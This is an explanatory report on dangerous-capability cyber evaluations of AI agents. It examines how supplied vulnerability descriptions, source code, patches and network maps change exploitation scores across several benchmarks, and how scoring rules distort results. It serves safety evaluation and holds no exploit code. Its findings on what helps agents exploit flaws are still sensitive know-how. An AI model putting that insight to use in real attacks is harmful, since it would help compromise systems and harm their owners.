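# Retrieval, reconnaissance and target documentation supplied to AI models under test

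## What a test gives the model and what an attacker can give it

AI companies, government institutes and outside researchers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a language model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, making a biological weapon or manipulating people on a large scale. Part of the setup is the information the model gets at the start. In a cyber test, a tester may give the model only a server's web address and an instruction to break in. An attacker using the same model on the same server may also give it the source code of the software running there, a report on a vulnerability in that software (a flaw that lets an outsider do what the owner never allowed), and a map of how the machines in the company's network connect. The test may then underestimate what the attacker will achieve, by an amount that depends on how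 much the extra material helps and whether the attacker could really get it.

### The terms

The simplest tests consist of written questions. In a *closed-book test*, the model answers a question, such as how a virus enters a cell, from what it learned in training, without documents or search. In an *open-book test*, the model has relevant documents or can search for them, so the same question might come with three review articles.

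Cyber tests more often use an *agent*, a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a terminal or a browser. It enters a command, reads the output and picks the next command, sometimes for hours. An agent makes a *cold start* when it gets a task and an entry point but no prior information about the target, like the agent above with its single web address. It must then do its own *reconnaissance*, which means gathering information about a target before or during an attack, such as finding out which programs on a server answer requests from outside. *Target documentation* is material about one specific target, such as its source code, network map or manuals, or a profile of a person. It includes a staff list from one company's finance department but not a general textbook on accounting fraud. A cold start differs from a closed book because an agent that knows nothing about its target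 may still have a browser to look things up.

Two settings differ in what the tester reveals about the flaw. In a *zero-day setting*, the tester does not tell the agent what the vulnerability is. The agent might get a running copy of a web shop and have to find a way in. In a *one-day setting*, it also gets the public description of a known vulnerability that the target's owner has not yet patched, such as a notice that the shop's login page mishandles certain names. A *proof of concept* is an input or program that shows a vulnerability can be triggered, such as a name that makes the login page crash. Crashing the page does not by itself give an attacker control of the server. Security professionals use "zero-day" for a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, but in a test the word describes only what the tester tells the agent. A tester can therefore build a zero-day setting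 around a ten-year-old flaw, which the model may remember from training.

*Uplift* is the difference in results between people with an AI model and comparable people without one, called the *control group*. If 30 of 100 novices finish a laboratory task with a model's help and 20 of 100 finish it without, the uplift is ten percentage points. A *human baseline* is the score of people who take the same test as a model, such as the average mark of a dozen virologists on the questions that the model answered.

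FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a news report of October 2026, defines "uplift" differently, as the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows. A trial instead compares people who have the model with a control group, whose members may have the whole internet. A model that merely finds public facts quickly will therefore look much more useful under FedScoop's definition than in a trial. The benchmark in the report, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions, on which the best of roughly 30 models reached about 67% accuracy. That score is for models answering questions, so measuring uplift in the trial sense would require testing people with and without a model.

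### Four kinds of supplied information

*General literature* is published knowledge about a field, such as textbooks, research papers, laboratory protocols and manuals for common software. Anyone with an internet connection can get most of it free or for the price of a journal article. Selecting from it is harder. Thousands of papers may touch on one family of viruses, and a novice does not know which five matter or which of the five contains a mistake. A tester who attaches the right five papers has also supplied an expert's judgement. A search tool leaves that selection to the model, though it may also find the answer to the test.

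*Information on a known weakness* belongs mostly to cyber tests. Anyone can search for published flaws for free in the National Vulnerability Database, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). With open-source software, whose code anyone may read, the repair is usually public as well, and a skilled reader can compare the code before and after to see what was wrong. Information on a flaw is much harder to get before publication. Only the finder and perhaps the software's maker know of the flaw, so an attacker has to discover it independently, steal it or buy it. The information also loses value over time, because it is of little use against an owner who has installed the repair.

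*Information on one target* varies most in how hard it is to get. Anyone can download the source code of open-source software, but to get the code of most company systems, somebody has to steal it, bribe an employee or work there. Commercial products commonly contain open-source parts, though, and an attacker can read those. An outsider can map a company's internet-facing machines in hours, but an attacker who has a map of the internal network has probably already broken in somewhere or has help from someone who works there. A person's name, employer and a few years of public posts take only time to collect, while private messages or medical records require a leak or a theft. A disgruntled employee may already have much of this material, and an intelligence service can get most of it.

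*Partial solutions* are the results of work that the model would otherwise have to do itself, such as the name of the faulty function in a large program, a working proof of concept, or a protocol in which somebody has already found and corrected the step that fails. Some of these are public. An attacker needs a skilled person for days or months to produce the others, but a tester can skip that work because whoever set the task usually has the answer on file. Of the four kinds, this is the one where a test can most easily differ from any real attacker's position, because it is the hardest for an attacker to obtain.

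The kinds of document overlap. A public notice that names the faulty function is both information on a known weakness and a partial solution. How much of the task is left once the model has read a document matters more than how the document is classified.

### Two opposite errors

Testers will understate the risk if they withhold what attackers have, and overstate it if they supply what attackers lack or do the hard step for the model.

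A little arithmetic shows how the errors work. Suppose a model succeeds at some attack with probability *s₀* when it starts cold and *s₁* when it has a certain document, and suppose a given kind of attacker has that document with probability *q*. If everything else is equal, the success rate that matters for this attacker is

*R = q × s₁ + (1 − q) × s₀.*

In an invented example, a model scores 5% from a cold start and 60% with the document. If the document is a public notice that nine attackers in ten would find, *R* is 54.5%, and a tester who reports only the cold start misses nearly all of it. If the document is an internal network map that one attacker in fifty could obtain, *R* is 6.1%, and a tester who reports only the informed run overstates it about tenfold. The two measurements are the same in both cases, and only *q* differs. Testing the model cannot measure *q*, which has to come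 from knowledge of attackers.

*q* also depends on which targets attackers choose, so it is not a fixed property of a document. An attacker who cannot get the source code of one company's system may pick another company that runs open-source software. An average over all companies would then be too low. Attackers who can obtain rare documents are also likely to be more skilled, so "everything else is equal" is a generous assumption.

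A cold start can also understate risk because many test targets are fictional companies on sealed-off networks. A fictional company has no former employees, no job adverts that mention its software and no passwords from an old leak, unless somebody invents them. An agent left to do its own reconnaissance may therefore find nothing, even if it is capable of finding such information about a real company.

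How much a test overstates a model's ability is harder to judge, because it depends on which step is hard. If finding a flaw takes an expert three weeks and exploiting it takes an afternoon, an agent that is told where the flaw is and exploits it has shown only that it can do the afternoon's work. The same hint gives away little if finding the flaw takes an afternoon and exploiting it takes three weeks. People can therefore agree on a test's results and still disagree about what they mean, because they disagree about which step was hard.

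Lopsided tests can still be useful. If a model fails even with every document an attacker could hope for, it will probably fail with fewer, although irrelevant files can confuse a model and make it do worse. Success from a cold start is alarming whatever attackers may have. Failure from a cold start and success with generous help are harder to interpret until somebody repeats the test at another *information level*, which is one step on a scale of conditions that differ only in how much the model is told.

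### What official and expert guidance asks of testers

The most specific commitments are European. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, whose final text dates from 10 July 2025, applies only to providers of the most advanced models, which the Commission describes as a small number. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers, according to the statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

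Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, the technical work of getting a model to show the full range of what it can do. Companies that sign the Code undertake to minimize the risk of under-elicitation, for example by fine-tuning the model, engineering prompts, or adjusting test-time compute (how much computation the model may spend on a task), rate limits, scaffolding (the software that turns the model into an agent) and tools. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in the risk scenario under study. They must also match the context in which they expect people to use the model, for instance with equivalent scaffolding or tool access.

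The second requirement brings in some open-book testing through tools, because a company that plans to sell its model with web search has to test it with something equivalent. Appendix 3 does not mention source code, vulnerability reports, papers or profiles supplied to the model, and a signatory could read it as requiring such documents or not. The glossary defines elicitation broadly enough to include a model's "affordances", roughly what its surroundings allow it to do, and the listed techniques are only examples. On that reading, matching a misuse actor includes matching the actor's files. But every example is a technical adjustment to the model or its software, and a company that made all of these adjustments and then ran a cold start could plausibly claim to have complied. The appendix entitles evaluation teams to information, including the system prompt, relevant training data and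 past test results, but that information is about the model and for the testers' own use.

Other passages support supplying more. Model evaluations must have external validity, meaning that their results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. One way for a company to demonstrate this is to document how the test environment departs from real conditions, and a missing network map would be such a departure. The Code's description of harmful manipulation includes personalised targeting, which nobody can test without giving the model some information about a person. The glossary also profiles the outsiders against whom a company must protect its own unreleased models: a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months, up to EUR 1 million and no existing access to the target organisation. This profile is close to what a tester would need to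 estimate *q*, but Appendix 3.2 does not use it.

These details have begun to matter for regulation. The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models date from 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 29 August the office sent its first formal requests for information, some about independent external evaluations. Signatories also commit to keeping a detailed description of their evaluations for the office, so an official could in principle ask what material the model was given.

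Companies' disclosures about elicitation follow the Code's list of examples fairly closely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reporting with Appendix 3.2 in a table. One entry lists flexible limits on the amount of text a model could process in cyber tests, and results over five attempts in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These measures let the model process more text or make more attempts, but they don't give it more information about the task.

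American guidance is voluntary, and NIST has issued it as a series of public drafts. The current version of AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is a second draft from January 2025. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, gives 15 March 2025 as the end of the consultation and lists no final version. The second draft has a new appendix on approaches to model evaluation. In its comments on the first draft, *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, the research institute IAPS recommended considering "available affordances". That term fits tools and access more naturally than documents, though it could be stretched to cover them.

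AI 800-2 concerns automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. NIST announced the initial draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and took comments until 31 March 2026. Whoever writes the tasks in a fixed benchmark decides much of what information they include, before an evaluator uses them. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), does not cover how evaluators should build their own evaluations. It also does not cover tests of agents, and instead refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents on matters such as scaffolding and the configuration of the sandbox, the closed-off environment in which an agent runs.

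A third NIST draft, SP 2400-801, is more recent and closer to the question. NIST announced it as *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" is short for super intelligence, and opened it for comment from 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027. Whoever designs an uplift study has to decide what information the people without the model may use, and that decision can change the result as much as anything given to the model.

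Chemical and biological tests also have a reporting standard. McCaslin and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 criteria in six categories, with worked examples of good reporting, so that outsiders can judge the quality of a test from a developer's published account. It is a checklist for disclosure and leaves test design to the developer. The original version covers only chemical and biological evaluations, which excludes cyber agents and persuasion experiments. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) applies the criteria to three model reports from spring 2025. All three predate the standard, so any gaps in them show how developers reported before they had such a checklist.

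## Vulnerability descriptions, source code and patches: tests that vary the information

None of this guidance covers how much a particular document would change a score. Academic researchers measured this in four cyber tests in 2024 and 2025 by running the same agents with different levels of information. The models are now old, so the scores are out of date. The comparisons between conditions still show how much a description or a patch can help an agent, and how a scoring rule can distort the results.

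### GPT-4 with and without the public description

The earliest and smallest of the four tests is *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). It used 15 flaws in open-source websites, Python packages and software for running containers (isolated packages for programs). Fourteen came from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue that gives each flaw a number and a short description, and one came from an academic paper. The agent, 91 lines of code built around GPT-4, had a browser, a terminal, a code interpreter and web search. It had five attempts at each flaw and passed if any of them succeeded.

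GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when given the vulnerability descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. Nine other models exploited none even with the descriptions, and two open-source vulnerability scanners found none. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and GPT-4 exploited nine of those when given the descriptions, so it was not simply remembering them.

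Fang and colleagues conclude that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it. Their own figures suggest that this is only part of the story. Without the description, the agent still identified the right flaw in 5 of the 15 cases, or 33.3%. If a flaw that the agent found for itself were as easy to exploit as one that somebody described to it, the success rate should have been

*33.3% × 86.7% = 28.9%,*

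or about 4.3 flaws out of 15. The agent exploited one. Failure to find the flaw therefore accounts for a fall from 13 to about 4.3, and something else has to account for the rest.

Part of the remainder may come from how attempts are counted. The 33.3% counts a flaw as identified if the agent named it in at least one of five attempts. If the agent named it in exactly one, it had only one chance to exploit that flaw, and its success rate on a single attempt was 40% even with the description. At 40%, five identified flaws should yield two exploits, and one or none would occur by chance about a third of the time. At 87%, the same result would occur about once in 700 times. Fang and colleagues do not give the number of attempts in which the agent identified each flaw, so the true comparison lies somewhere between these two, and the missing exploits may reflect a real effect or mostly the counting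 method.

A real effect is also plausible, because a description gives the agent more than the flaw's location. It identifies the type of attack. Without that, the agent typically picked one type, such as inserting database commands into a web form, and tried variations of it without going back to consider others. A description also confirms that a flaw exists, which makes it sensible to keep trying after ten failures. Finally, an agent with web search could use the wording of a public notice to look for someone else's account of the same flaw, though Fang and colleagues do not report how often theirs did.

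A vulnerability description sometimes supplies a fact that is hard to discover from outside. One of the 15 flaws depends on how an online shop's server handles two database operations that arrive at nearly the same moment, which a visitor to the website can't easily observe.

The limit on how much text the model could take in at once may also have held the agent back. The agent took an average of 24.3 actions with the description and 21.3 without it, although it had more to do without it. Fang and colleagues suspect that the limit partly explains this. A model that uses most of the available space to find a vulnerability has little left for exploiting it.

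Fifteen cases are enough to support the main result but not the breakdown. The 95% confidence interval for 13 successes in 15 cases is about 60% to 98%, and for one success in 15 it is about 0.2% to 32%. The intervals do not overlap, so the description clearly helped on this set. For one exploit out of five identified flaws, the interval is from under 1% to about 72%, which rules out very little. The paper also reports that the agent identified 55.6% of the 11 flaws that postdate its training data. That figure cannot be right, because 55.6% of 11 is about six and the agent identified only five flaws in total. The researchers tested only flaws they could reproduce, after discarding others with vague descriptions or broken software. A vague description would presumably have helped the agent less.

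### When an agent did better with less

A year later, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) reported a much smaller gap. It used 40 web applications with critical flaws that entered the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) in May and June 2024. In the zero-day setting, the agent got the application's address and a list of eight acceptable results, such as logging in as the administrator, changing the database or making the site stop responding. In the one-day setting, it also got the NVD's description of the flaw. Three agent programs, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, had five attempts at each application.

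The best results were 13% in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting, a difference of about five applications. But the paper's introduction gives 13% as the one-day result, so this difference is uncertain.

The gap is smaller partly because the two studies score success differently. Fang and colleagues judged by hand whether the agent had exploited the flaw in question. Zhu and colleagues' automatic grader checks only whether one of the eight results has occurred, regardless of which flaw the agent used. This raises the zero-day score, because an agent can succeed without finding the described flaw.

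AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent program, succeeded more often over five attempts without the description than with it. According to Zhu and colleagues, without the description it found easier flaws than the one described. In their example, a payroll application, the public description concerns one page, but AutoGPT got in through an easier flaw in the login form. A description of a difficult flaw can therefore keep an agent from spending its time on easier ones.

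The example is weaker than it looks, though. Zhu and colleagues label it a one-day run in their detailed account, which would mean that AutoGPT had the description and did not follow it. The example proves that the easier flaw was there, but not that the description led the agent away from such flaws. With 40 applications, a difference of one or two could also be chance.

A tool can also take the place of a description. Zhu and colleagues gave one of the agent programs, T-Agent, a standard utility that automatically tests websites for database flaws. Reading a protected database table accounted for 68% of T-Agent's successes without descriptions and 30% with them. The utility can find such a flaw without a description, so the agent depended less on having one. Attackers can download the utility too, so a tester who leaves it out will overstate how much the description matters.

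Neither test supplied the source code, even though all the software was open source. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) criticise CVE-Bench for this in *BountyBench*. Their own benchmark supplies the code in every condition, as does the fourth test, CyberGym. Each of the four tests either always includes the code in the starting material or never does, so none measures what source code adds by itself. Comparing results across the benchmarks would not isolate that effect either, because they also differ in their models, targets and scoring.

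### From bare code to the patch

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is by far the largest of the four and has the most detailed scale of information levels. It contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. Google's OSS-Fuzz service found them by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs until something breaks. The agent has to produce one input, a proof of concept, that crashes the unrepaired program but not the repaired one. At every level, it can test its inputs on a running copy of the unrepaired program.

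| Level | What the agent gets | How an outsider could get it | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Source code from before the repair | Download it | 3.5% |
| 1 | Also a short description of the flaw | Read the public notice, or the note that accompanies the repair | 9.4% |
| 2 | Also a crash trace | Only if somebody who triggered the crash publishes it | Well above level 1 |
| 3 | Also the patch and the repaired code | Download them once the project releases the repair | Well above level 1 |

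At level 0, GPT-4.1 has a median of 387,491 lines of code to search. At level 1, it also gets a vulnerability description with a median length of 24 words, and its success rate rises from 3.5% to 9.4% (141 of 1,507 tasks). Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, a re-implementation of the benchmark, cites the 9.4% for comparison with its own runs, in which the agent has no internet access.

The short descriptions are quite informative. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write them from the notes that programmers attached to the repairs, and discarded flaws whose notes did not give an approximate location and cause. They checked 150 of the remaining flaws, and only six lacked the information needed to locate the problem. Public notices are often vaguer. Zhu and colleagues describe the ones in CVE-Bench as often brief and high-level, so a description can give agents quite different amounts of information in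 different tests.

A description might help a model recall a flaw from its training data, which would inflate the gain from descriptions on older flaws. Of 142 flaws that became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended, the agent succeeded on five (3.5%) at level 0 and eight (5.6%) at level 1. On older flaws, it succeeded on 9.7% at level 1. But Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between old and new flaws at level 1, and eight successes are too few to settle the question.

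At level 2, the agent also gets a crash trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program failed, with file names and line numbers. At level 3, it gets the patch as well. The median patch changes seven lines in one file, so it narrows the search from hundreds of thousands of lines to a handful. Wang and colleagues report that both additions greatly improve GPT-4.1's results.

However, the extra material at level 3 made searching harder. The agent ran an average of 30.1 simple file searches per task at level 1 and 22.1 at level 2, as one would expect if the trace showed it where to look. At level 3, where the agent had two copies of the program to search, the average rose to 27.2, and more of the searches failed than at any other level.

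Researchers disagree about which level is realistic. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses level 1 and calls it the most realistic of the four because a developer who receives a bug report has the code and a description, while the higher levels "leak parts of the solution". That is a fair account of the developer's position, but not of the position of someone who attacks after the bug has been patched. Wang and colleagues designed level 3 around that attacker, and they note that attackers routinely study patches to work out how to attack unpatched systems.

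Stopping at level 1 is odd for open-source software, because the patch is usually as public as the note from which the description comes. The chance that an attacker has the patch, *q*, is therefore close to 1, and the level 3 score is the relevant one. With closed-source software, the attacker may have only the description, or may have to reconstruct the change by comparing the two versions of the compiled program, a harder task that none of the four tests covers.

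To check that every flaw in CVE-Bench was exploitable, Zhu and colleagues wrote a reference exploit for each one. They started from a published proof of concept if there was one, and otherwise from the description and any patch. Setting up the software and finishing the exploit took 5 to 24 person-hours per flaw. The agents were given the description at most, so these hours are not a human baseline for the agents' task.

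### Why level 0 hides discoveries

GPT-4.1's score of 3.5% at level 0 may understate its ability to find flaws, because the score counts only the flaw that the project later repaired. At level 0 the agent can look for any flaw in the program. If it finds a different one, its input will usually crash the repaired version too and so will not count.

The instructions make this worse by telling general-purpose agents to stop as soon as an input crashes the unrepaired program. If a program had five equally obvious flaws, one of which was the target, a perfect flaw-finder that stopped at its first success would score 20%. Comparing that with its score at level 1 would suggest that the model depended heavily on descriptions, even though it needed none to find flaws.

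Across all of Wang and colleagues' experiments, 759 inputs caused these unrewarded crashes in repaired versions of 60 projects. Of those inputs, 35 also crashed the newest version. After removing duplicates, the researchers had nine previously unreported flaws, which had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days. Other crashes exposed 18 incomplete repairs.

They then ran two models under level 0 conditions on the latest versions of 431 projects, with no target flaw. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes, which led to seven confirmed new flaws, and GPT-5 produced 56 crashes, which led to 22. Both models found four of the same flaws, so the total was 25. These counts can't be read as success rates, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find, and Google's fuzzing service had already tested the same projects. But they show that a model with a very low level 0 score could discover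 flaws that experts and automatic tools had missed.

The scoring can also err in the model's favour. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) points out that the two versions of the program may differ by more than the patch. An input may trigger a neighbouring flaw that also disappeared between the versions, and the checker will accept it as the target. The paper audits one complete run, in which the agent's final input crashed the unpatched program in 1,435 of the 1,507 tasks, and measures how much the pass rate changes when a pass requires triggering the target flaw itself. This problem affects every level, while the uncounted discoveries matter most at level 0, where nothing directs the agent to the target.

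### What a hint is worth in dollars

BountyBench uses 25 real software systems with 40 security flaws, and prices the flaws using "bug bounties", the payments organisations make to outsiders who report them. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the systems and tested eight agents on them, with up to three attempts per task and four levels of information. The agent started with the code and the running system, then also received the weakness class (a standard label such as "missing authorization check"), then the title of the bounty report, and finally the whole report.

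| Agent | Bounties, no hint | Bounties, weakness class | Tasks solved, no hint | Tasks solved, full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | $1,350 | $2,700 | 5.0% | 57.5% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI, o3-high | $3,720 | $6,630 | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI, o4-mini | $2,400 | $1,475 | 5.0% | 32.5% |
| Custom agent, o3-high | $0 | $1,350 | 0.0% | 37.5% |
| Custom agent, GPT-4.1 | $0 | $2,400 | 0.0% | 55.0% |
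| Custom agent, Gemini 2.5 | $1,080 | $125 | 2.5% | 40.0% |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 | $1,025 | $3,575 | 5.0% | 67.5% |
| Custom agent, DeepSeek-R1 | $125 | $450 | 2.5% | 37.5% |

The eight agents found flaws worth a total of $9,700 in bounties without a hint, and $18,705, nearly twice as much, when told the weakness class. These totals count a bounty once for every agent that found it. Counting each bounty only once gives $5,825 and $8,830, a rise of about half, which is a better estimate of the hint's value to somebody who could run all eight agents.

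Two agents earned less with the label than without it, but this may reflect chance rather than confusion caused by the label. Awards for reporting a flaw ranged from $40 to $30,485, and each agent had only a few successes, so a single large award can determine which total is higher. Memorization is less of a concern here, because $7,920 of the $9,700 came from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended.

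An attacker does not have to obtain the weakness class, unlike most hints, because fewer than 1,000 classes exist and an attacker can try them one after another. Zhang and colleagues compare this to spending more computing time on the problem. They estimate that OpenAI's Codex CLI with the o3-high model, when given the weakness class, cost about $98 for the 40 tasks, or $2.44 per task, and found an average of $166 in bounties per task. At that rate, trying all 1,000 classes would cost about $2,440 per task and lose money, but trying only the 27 that occur in BountyBench would cost about $66 and make a profit. This rough calculation assumes that a run costs the same with the wrong class as with the right one, and that somebody sorts out the false alarms for free. But it suggests that testers could reasonably supply the weakness class even when simulating an attacker who knows nothing.

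The jump to the full report is much larger. The custom GPT-4.1 agent went from solving none of the 40 tasks to solving 22. Not all of that gain comes from the report, because at this last step the agent also receives a script that checks whether its exploit has worked and any details it needs to carry the exploit out. In one task, a flaw lets a user of a platform for AI developers delete another customer's project. The agent with the full report gets the identifier of the project it has to delete, while the agent without hints has to notice the missing check and find a project to try it on. Marking also differs, since an agent without hints may succeed with any of the flaws the researchers added to the system, while an agent with the report must exploit the one described in the report. As at CyberGym's level 0, flaws outside the researchers' list mostly earn no credit.

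### The level that companies report

CyberGym scores have risen very quickly since these papers appeared. The best result in Wang and colleagues' tests was 22.0%, from GPT-5 with high reasoning effort on a subset of 300 tasks. Anthropic then reported about 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, by the security company depthfirst. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, also by depthfirst, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026 and that several companies now claim more than 90%. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) also lists 83.1% for Mythos and gives 85.6% for GPT-5.5 Cyber.

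According to depthfirst, most of the industry publishes level 1 results. The official CyberGym leaderboard also ranks level 1 results. It counts a task as solved if any of an agent's trials succeeds, so entries with different numbers of trials are hard to compare. depthfirst sells security products and would like customers to look beyond this benchmark, but the leaderboard's rules support its main point.

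A high level 1 score shows that a model can usually crash a program when given its source code and a good description of a known flaw. This is useful to an attacker whose target has not installed the patch. CyberGym does not test whether the model can go from a crash to control of a computer, and a level 1 score does not measure how often the model would find the flaw unaided.

Training can improve a model's score more than a vulnerability description does. *Feyospace-v1* reports that additional training on examples raised one model in Alibaba's Qwen series from 9.75% to 51.29% on CyberGym in an unchanged test set-up. GPT-4.1 gained about six percentage points from the description. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but a model that fails at some level may need more training rather than more information.

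### Whether the gap shrinks as models improve

A model that fails or succeeds at every task shows no gap between information levels, so as models improve, the gap must widen before it can narrow. In Fang and colleagues' test, nine models scored zero even with the description, so removing it could not lower their scores, while GPT-4's score fell by 80 points. Similarly, most of BountyBench's agents in 2025 found almost nothing without hints, so the agents that made the best use of a full report had the widest gaps. Zhang and colleagues expected the low-information conditions to become the informative ones as agents improved.

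Extra information is already making less difference for the highest-scoring models on CyberGym because their scores have little room to rise. A model that scores 83% at level 1 can gain at most 17 percentage points from a crash trace and a patch, and one that scores 90% can gain at most ten. Leaving out the patch was a serious omission when GPT-4.1 scored 9.4%, but it can no longer change the strongest models' results much, at least on flaws of this type, which are nearly all memory errors in C and C++ programs.

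The uncertainty is now at the lower end. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort reproduced the described flaw in about 2.3 times as large a share of tasks as GPT-4.1, and found about three times as many new flaws in the open-ended runs. This suggests that discovery was improving at least as fast as reproduction, but two models from 2025 cannot establish a trend. A published level 0 score for a 2026 model would still need careful interpretation, because the scoring would leave a gap even if the model could find every flaw. A fair comparison would let the agent continue after its first crash and count every flaw that a person could confirm. That takes far more work than running an automatic checker, which may be one reason companies prefer level 1.

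*AgentCyberRange* (2026) models its three information levels on CyberGym's and applies them to simulated company networks, where the missing information is often the network's layout.

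## Network maps and hints: tests in simulated company networks

An agent that has a program's source code can open any file at any time, so the faulty lines are always within reach, though the code may run to hundreds of thousands of lines. In a company network, the agent first sees only the machines that answer requests from outside. It can reach the others only through a machine it has already taken over, and most of them are not worth attacking. It therefore has to repeat its reconnaissance after each takeover, and every wrong choice wastes time and may set off an alarm.

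The eight simulated networks, or cyber ranges, in *AgentCyberRange* contain 156 hosts (machines on the network), of which only 43 lie on an intended route of attack. The other 113 are decoys or supporting services, so much of the task is finding the right hosts. An agent that picked hosts at random would waste nearly three attempts in four.

### What the agents were up against

Researchers at Fudan University built the benchmark in two parts. The web part has 110 flaws in 15 real applications, such as online shops and blogging software. Of these, 56 were public and 18 undisclosed, and the researchers planted the other 36 behind ordinary pages. In the network part, the agent breaks into a machine at the edge of a range and moves inwards. It scores by leaving a marker file on each host it takes over.

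Both parts have three information levels, modelled on CyberGym's four. On the web tasks, the agent gets the site's address at level 0, the addresses of the vulnerable pages at level 1, and the type of flaw on each page at level 2. In the networks, it gets only the entry points at level 0. Level 1 adds a map of the subnets (sections of the network) and the machines that connect them. Level 2 adds details of specific weaknesses, which may be the catalogue number of a known flaw, a misconfiguration or the place where somebody left a password.

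Level 0 is close to a cold start, but the agents still get some guidance. In the network instructions, the researchers told them that more hosts lay behind the entry points, warned them not to spend as much effort on decoys as on real hosts, and advised them to take many hosts rather than gain full control of one. A professional attacker would probably assume most of this. The agents also had a standard set of attack tools and short instructions for using them.

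Six agents made three runs at each level, with up to 150 steps per web application, 500 steps per network and two hours per task. The table gives the average success rate over the three runs.

| Model | Web, level 0 | Web, level 1 | Web, level 2 | Network, level 0 | Network, level 1 | Network, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 32.1% | 33.0% | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 20.6% | 23.9% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
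| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 21.5% | 20.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 14.9% | 14.9% | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 14.6% | 20.6% | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the same agent often found different flaws on different runs. GPT-5.5 found 31 of the 110 web flaws in at least one of its three level 0 runs, but only 17 of them in two or more.

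### Finding the right page

On the web tasks, almost all of the gain came from knowing which pages were vulnerable. The list of pages added an average of 8.9 percentage points across the six agents, and the type of flaw added another 1.1. For GPT-5.5, the gains were 16.1 and 0.9 points. The paper's text gives the largest gain from the list as 21.81 points, but the largest in its tables is 19.09, for GPT-5.5 when a flaw counts as solved if any of the three runs succeeded.

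The failed runs support the same conclusion. The Fudan researchers counted the interactions, such as logging in or placing an order, needed to reach each flaw from a site's start page. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws that were two interactions deep and 11% of those that were six deep. The agents mostly stayed on surface pages and common routes. Deep flaws could also be harder to exploit once found. Breaking down the results by depth for agents that already had the list would distinguish between the two explanations.

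A rough calculation gives an idea of how often the agents found the right pages unaided. If the list did nothing except save the agent the search, the share of vulnerable pages that GPT-5.5 found by itself, weighted towards those it could exploit, would be

*16.1% ÷ 32.1% = 50%.*

The same calculation gives 71% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 25% for Kimi-2.6. These figures are probably too low, because the list also saves steps. An application has about seven flaws on average, so an agent with 150 steps has about 20 per flaw, including those it uses on harmless pages. With the list, it can use all 150 on vulnerable pages.

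GPT-5.5 was the only agent that visibly used tools designed to discover hidden pages, but it still gained the most percentage points from the list of pages. It was also the best at exploiting a flaw once it had the page, so each listed page helped it more.

Telling agents the flaw's type helped little in *AgentCyberRange*, where they already had the page and could try the likely types one after another. In BountyBench, agents got the weakness class without a location, and it nearly doubled their total bounties. How much a hint helps depends on which hints came before it, so a tester who adds them in a different order may get different gains.

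Whether an attacker would have the list depends on the flaw. A public notice may name the page for the 56 public flaws, but no such notice exists for the 18 undisclosed flaws or the 36 planted ones. The level 1 score combines all three groups, so it overestimates how well an attacker who relies on public notices would do. Scores for the 56 public flaws alone would give a better estimate.

The level 0 score, by contrast, understates what the agents found, as it does in CyberGym. The automatic checker credits an exploit only if it matches a page on the researchers' list, but the agents also found valid flaws that were not on it. For example, GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image workflows, that could let an attacker tamper with the program's files. The researchers confirmed such findings by hand but left them out of the scores.

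### Why the map added so little

Inside the networks, GPT-5.5's score rose from 31.7% at level 0 to 46.3% at level 2. The map added 0.8 points and the specific weaknesses added 13.8. Across all six agents, the average score fell by 0.9 points with the map and then rose by 9.1 with the weaknesses.

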